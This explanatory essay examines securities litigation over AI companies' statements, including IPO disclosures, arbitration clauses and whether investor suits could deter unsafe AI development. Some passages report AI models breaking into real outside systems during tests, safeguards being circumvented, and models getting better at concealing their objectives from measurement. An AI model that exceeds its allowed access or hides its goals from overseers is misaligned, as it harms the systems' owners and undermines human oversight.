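No reliable dismissal rate exists for AI cases. Law360's analysis covers nine rulings on suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and in all nine the judge granted the company's motion to dismiss at least in part. But a partial dismissal can let investors continue the suit, as happened in GigaCloud, one of the nine. The article concluded that AI cases were no more likely to survive than other securities suits. For comparison, NERA counts 65 dismissals and 40 settlements among all federal securities class actions that ended in the first half of 2026.

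Shah and colleagues found eight AI settlements by the end of January 2026. The median was about $4.1 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The average was about $33 million, but the self-driving truck company TuSimple's $189 million settlement made up more than 70% of the total. Without it, the average would be about $10.7 million. Shah and colleagues warn against reading much into so small a sample.

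Timing also makes the early results look worse for investors. Cooley (2026), a law firm summarising NERA's data, puts the median time from filing at 1.5 years for dismissals and 3.7 years for settlements. At that pace, a typical suit filed in 2024 that settles would do so in late 2027 or 2028. The low median may therefore reflect which cases ended first more than what AI claims are worth.

### Who pays

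Companies and their insurers pay most settlements, and the executives who made the statements rarely contribute much. The insurance broker Gallagher's *Securities Class Actions Mid-Year Report* (2026) describes settlement size as a "zero-sum game" between plaintiffs' lawyers on one side and companies and their insurers on the other. But shareholders are on both sides, because when a company pays its defrauded investors, the money comes from a business that all its shareholders own, including those same investors.

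In the example above, a settlement of $10.8 million gives the defrauded buyers $1.08 a share before legal fees. If the company pays it without insurance, the payment costs each of its 100 million shares about 11 cents. An investor who bought one in ten of her shares during the deception would recover about as much as she lost through the payment, and legal fees would leave her slightly worse off. Insurance spreads the cost across many companies, whose shareholders fund it through premiums.

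Defenders of these suits reply that not all investors hold such a mixture. Someone who put her savings into one AI company at the inflated price gains more from a settlement than she loses, while shareholders who sold during the deception may have profited from it. The threat of a suit can also deter lies, because a company that is sued faces legal costs, higher insurance premiums and the exposure of its internal records.

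The first reply justifies some compensation, but the suits return only a small part of the damages. Deterrence is a better argument for them, though its strength depends on the company's size. A $20 million settlement could ruin a small software firm but would barely affect Microsoft. For a large company, the exchange of evidence that CVS now faces may deter more than the likely payment.

### Companies that bar class actions

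A company may also be able to prevent class actions. On September 17, 2025, the SEC dropped its longstanding opposition to companies going public with mandatory arbitration clauses, which send investors' claims to private arbitrators and can require each shareholder to bring a claim alone. Natalia Renta, who opposes the policy, reports in Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* that of the more than 330 companies that had gone public by October 2026, only SpaceX had used it.

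Renta suggests that the others may see such clauses as bad for business. That is plausible, but many may have had little choice. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, which amended its corporate law in 2025 and appears to have ruled these clauses out. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so the amendment does not apply to it.

SpaceX's terms send shareholder disputes to arbitration and the Texas Business Court and prohibit class actions. Lawyers told Law360 that someone would certainly challenge these terms in court (*SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*). No court is known to have ruled on them.

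Supporters of arbitration argue that class actions are expensive, are often weak and give companies a reason to stay private. Atkins presented the new policy as part of his plan to "Make IPOs Great Again". Renta answers that the number of listings rose in 2026 even though almost no company used the clause, and that class actions have recovered about $100 billion for investors over 30 years.

If courts uphold the clause, small investors will lose the most. Someone with 100 shares in the example above has damages of $2,000, which would not pay for an expert to calculate them. A large pension fund could afford to bring its own claim, and lawyers could file thousands of small claims together. The lawyers who spoke to Law360 warned that SpaceX might face an impractical number of proceedings, which could make the clause less attractive to other companies. But arbitration is usually private and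 its decisions do not bind later courts, so other investors might learn little from even a successful claim about what the company had said or known. The clause does not stop the SEC or prosecutors from acting against SpaceX.

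## Whether securities law can make AI developers safer

None of the SEC's AI cases has concerned a model's dangers, but the antifraud rules would cover a developer that misled investors about them. For that threat to make developers safer, five things have to be true:

1. The developer answers to investors under US law.
2. It made a specific statement about safety that someone can check.
3. The statement was false or misleading, and the developer had the intent that the law requires.
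4. Investors lost money when the truth came out.
5. The threat of a case makes the developer more careful, and not just vaguer or quieter.

The SEC does not have to show that anyone lost money, and Section 11 does not require intent.

Suppose a listed AI lab says in its February annual report that every model passes a hazard test before release. The test measures whether a model can help an untrained person make a nerve agent. In May, with a rival about to launch, the lab releases a new model without running the test.

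### Which developers answer to US investors

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have traded on US exchanges for years. SpaceX, which owns Grok developer xAI, joined them in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private but preparing to list. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on its listing.

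OpenAI already has to tell its investors the truth, just as Nate had to. A stock market listing adds regular public reports, a share price that reacts to news, and buyers who can sue as a class, though SpaceX's buyers can't if its ban on class actions holds up. Developers abroad are harder to sue. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 only over securities that trade on a US exchange or that they bought in the United States, so they can't use the rule against a Chinese lab that sells its shares only in Hong Kong.

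A lawsuit may matter more than usual at Anthropic because ordinary shareholders have little say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Shareholders who think the company is being reckless can sell their shares or sue, but they cannot vote out its leaders.

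### Safety statements that a court could check

Much of what developers say about safety is too vague to test. In September 2026, a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A judge would probably treat that statement as puffery.

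On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as the company needed to be confident that they were safe (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). This pledge is firmer than the claim about safeguards, but it depends on the company's own confidence, so a plaintiff would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders lacked that confidence when they released a model. The prospectus, the part of the registration statement that investors receive, may also weaken the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If that reading is right, investors would struggle to argue that they expected Anthropic to slow down alone.

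Some statements in the prospectus are much easier to check. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and said it had found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The company's logs and its investigators' messages would probably show whether it had such evidence when it filed. Under Section 11, an honest mistake would not excuse the company if the statement was false.

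The lab's sentence about the hazard test is just as specific, but it was true in February, and skipping the test in May does not make it false. The lab breaks Rule 10b-5 only if it repeats the claim after May, or if it was already planning in February to skip the test. The investors must also show that whoever repeated the claim knew the test had been skipped or recklessly ignored that fact. That could be difficult if the engineers never told the executives.

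If the lab had never mentioned the test, the same release, with the same danger, would probably be lawful under Rule 10b-5(b).

### When warnings protect a company

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, by Mills's count. They include a warning that people inside and outside the company are concerned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

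Such warnings help a company defend itself in court. They can protect a forecast under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, even in an IPO. They also affect how a reasonable investor would understand the company's more optimistic statements. An Anthropic shareholder who loses money when a model causes a disaster will find it hard to argue that the company didn't disclose the risk.

A warning about risks does not excuse a false statement about the present. A lab that warned that its tests might miss some dangers would still be liable for claiming to have run a test it had skipped.

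A company's warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In *Smith v. Gap*, a May 2026 decision about the clothing retailer, the Second Circuit gave companies considerable leeway to issue general warnings. Investors in Anthropic would probably sue in California, where the Ninth Circuit has been stricter. In 2023 that court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

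Anthropic seems to have drafted its filing with this problem in mind. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and described the break-ins as events that had occurred. The threat of liability may have encouraged this candor, though the company had published accounts of the break-ins before it filed.

Some critics think the filing still understates the danger. Mowshowitz objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems (failures to make models do what people intend) as ordinary problems. The State of AI, a news site, contrasts the company's disclosure duties with the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s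 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The critics may be right about the tone, but they would have a weak legal case. Hubinger and Amodei gave their estimates in public, so investors could take them into account, and the sentence in the prospectus is literally true. The sentence also doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, since a company can warn that its product might end civilization and still build it as planned.

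### Precedents from aircraft and self-driving cars

The closest precedent for a securities case about safety claims is the SEC's action against Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that the company already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

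Boeing's phrase about the skies sounds like puffery, but the company was answering a question many people were asking, and it had specific information to the contrary. An AI developer that called its model safe the week after an accident could be in the same position. The SEC alleged only negligence against Boeing, and it could do the same against an AI developer.

Private investors have found it harder. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued, alleging that Boeing had claimed to put safety first while rushing production. The Fourth Circuit reversed class certification over the investors' method for calculating damages. They can seek certification again, but a court could accept all their allegations about Boeing's safety culture and still refuse to let them sue as a class.

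The suit against Tesla was partly about the safety of its driver-assistance software. A judge dismissed it after a former employee's account proved too vague. Many of the disputed statements were predictions about what the software would eventually do. AI developers also talk a great deal about the future, and they will be able to defend those statements as predictions too.

Other authorities acted faster than investors could against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not make the dragging clear to regulators. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Shareholders sued General Motors, alleging that it had exaggerated how well the cars drove themselves.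 In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with a federal regulator and agreed to pay $500,000. The suspension, which took the cars off the road, was a much more serious penalty.

### Whether investors lose money

Investors cannot recover damages unless the truth lowers the share price, and news about AI safety may not do that. Meta and Google confirmed in August and September 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported. Neither disclosure is known to have clearly lowered the share price or led to an investor suit. Anthropic revealed similar incidents before its IPO, and its shares still opened 34% above the offer price. The shares might have opened higher without the incidents, but the incidents did not keep investors away.

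If the lab's shares do not move when a journalist reveals the skipped test, its investors have no damages, even if the lab clearly lied. The shares might even rise if traders are pleased that the lab beat its rival to market. The SEC could still bring a case if it thought the test was material to investors, but the lab would argue that the flat share price proves it was not.

Now suppose the price falls by $6, from $100 to $94, because customers cancel contracts. The investors have a good case, and it helps them that the lab's precise claim, "Every model passes our hazard test," matches the bad news exactly. In a case against Goldman Sachs, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges should consider how general a statement was when deciding whether it affected the price. An appeals court later decertified the class because the bank's broad assurances about conflicts of interest did not match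 the specific misconduct that had moved its shares. A lab's statement that "we take safety seriously" would have the same weakness.

Section 11 also limits damages in a way that could matter at Anthropic. It counts what a buyer paid only up to the offer price, which was $83. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News. A buyer at that price would lose more than $13 a share if the shares fell to $84, but would have no Section 11 damages. The price would have to fall by about 15% before the company owed that buyer anything under Section 11.

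Suppose instead that someone uses the untested model to make a nerve agent and kills ten people. The victims' families have no securities claim, because only people who bought or sold the shares can sue under Rule 10b-5. They would have to rely on ordinary injury law. Shareholders could recover if the lab had lied about the test and the deaths lowered the share price, so they might be compensated before the families were.

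Chakravorti (2026) similarly argues, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the prospectus describes the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out much of the risk to everyone else. He proposes an additional "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the authority to overrule it. This would fill a gap in disclosure, but people outside the company could not easily enforce it unless a statute gave them the right.

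### Whether the threat changes what developers do

In the earlier example, the lab's shares fell by $6. If investors had bought 150 million shares after the false statement and still held them when the price fell, their damages would be $900 million. At 5.4% of damages, the median rate for recent settlements, the lab would pay about $49 million. If it had expected a one in four chance of exposure, its expected cost would have been about $12 million. If running the test would have delayed the launch by three weeks, and the model earns $100 million a week, a lab that considered only these figures would skip the test.

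The lab would also consider the fall in its share price, which wipes out $6 billion if it has a billion shares. Executives who own shares bear part of that loss. But the cancelled contracts cause the fall, and it would happen even if nobody could sue. The lawsuit contributes most when it uncovers something that would otherwise have stayed secret.

Research on these suits gives some support to the idea that they deter misconduct. In *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2022), the law professor Emily Strauss compared ordinary class actions with those over misconduct that mainly hurt people other than shareholders. Judges dismissed the second kind less often, and those suits settled for more money. A company that endangers outsiders therefore faces a real threat, but its size depends on the share price, so an AI developer would pay more for a harmless scandal that alarmed its customers than for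 a death that the market ignored.

In *Disasters and Disclosures* (2019), Donald Langevoort, another law professor, wrote about suits that follow corporate catastrophes. Deterrence is hard in such cases because managers may sincerely believe they have a risk under control. They do not expect to be sued for fraud, since they do not think they are lying, and plaintiffs will have trouble proving scienter. This probably applies to AI developers more than to most companies, because experts disagree about the danger.

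Liability can also discourage a company from running hazard tests, because a lab that never runs one has no bad result to hide and no passing rate to misstate. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives. When a company can measure less, it is harder to prove that it knew its assurances were false.

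The easiest response to a lawsuit is often to change the wording. After a settlement, a lab's lawyers might replace "every model passes" with "we generally evaluate our models", which would protect the company without making any model safer. A study of more than 30,000 annual reports by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing. This is what one would expect if lawyers wrote the warnings mainly for protection, but the study did not test whether fear of lawsuits caused the increase, and more companies were also using AI by 2024. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

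Boeing's record is not encouraging either. The panel blew off about 16 months after the company paid the SEC $200 million. One accident cannot show that the penalty had no effect, but it was only about 0.3% of Boeing's revenue that year, and the SEC imposed it for what the company said rather than for how it built aircraft.

Being listed may also make a developer less safe. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic now faces pressure from shareholders for profits. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics expect this pressure to test the company's commitment to safety. The founders' votes should protect them from some of it, but employees' shares can still lose value when a rival releases a better model first.

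The threat of having to pay afterward could do little to deter the worst outcomes. Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that such an incident would bankrupt even without investor lawsuits has little reason to fear them.

### Laws aimed more directly at safety

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A violation does not require anyone to have bought shares or lost money, and the law applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If the lab's framework included the hazard test, skipping the test would violate the law even if the lab had never mentioned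 it to investors.

SB 53 therefore deals with most of the difficulties in the lab's case, but its penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum per violation is $1 million, less than the lab earns from its new model in two hours. The law may have more effect by making developers commit themselves in writing. A lab that must publish its testing rules cannot easily be vague about its testing, and investors can quote those rules in a securities suit.

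Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, against directors who failed to supervise it. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance to settle a derivative suit over its alleged antitrust violations. Such a settlement can change how a company works, whereas a class action usually only transfers money. Directors are hard to sue because shareholders generally have to show bad faith. But in 2021 a Delaware judge let a derivative suit proceed against Boeing's directors, who had allegedly set up no system of their own for monitoring aircraft safety, and the suit settled for $237.5 million. A board that never asked to see the lab's test results could face a similar claim, while a board that had a working system but missed a single skipped test probably would not.

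Anthropic's shareholders have another way to sue because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of the people it affects against those of its shareholders. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to enforce that duty. The directors meet that duty if they made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce it.

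Nonprofit groups took a more direct approach in November 2026, when they sued to halt frontier AI development. Their case does not depend on what any developer told its investors, but they will generally have to show that they face a concrete injury themselves and that existing law forbids the work. Courts are also reluctant to stop an entire line of research over harm that has not yet happened.
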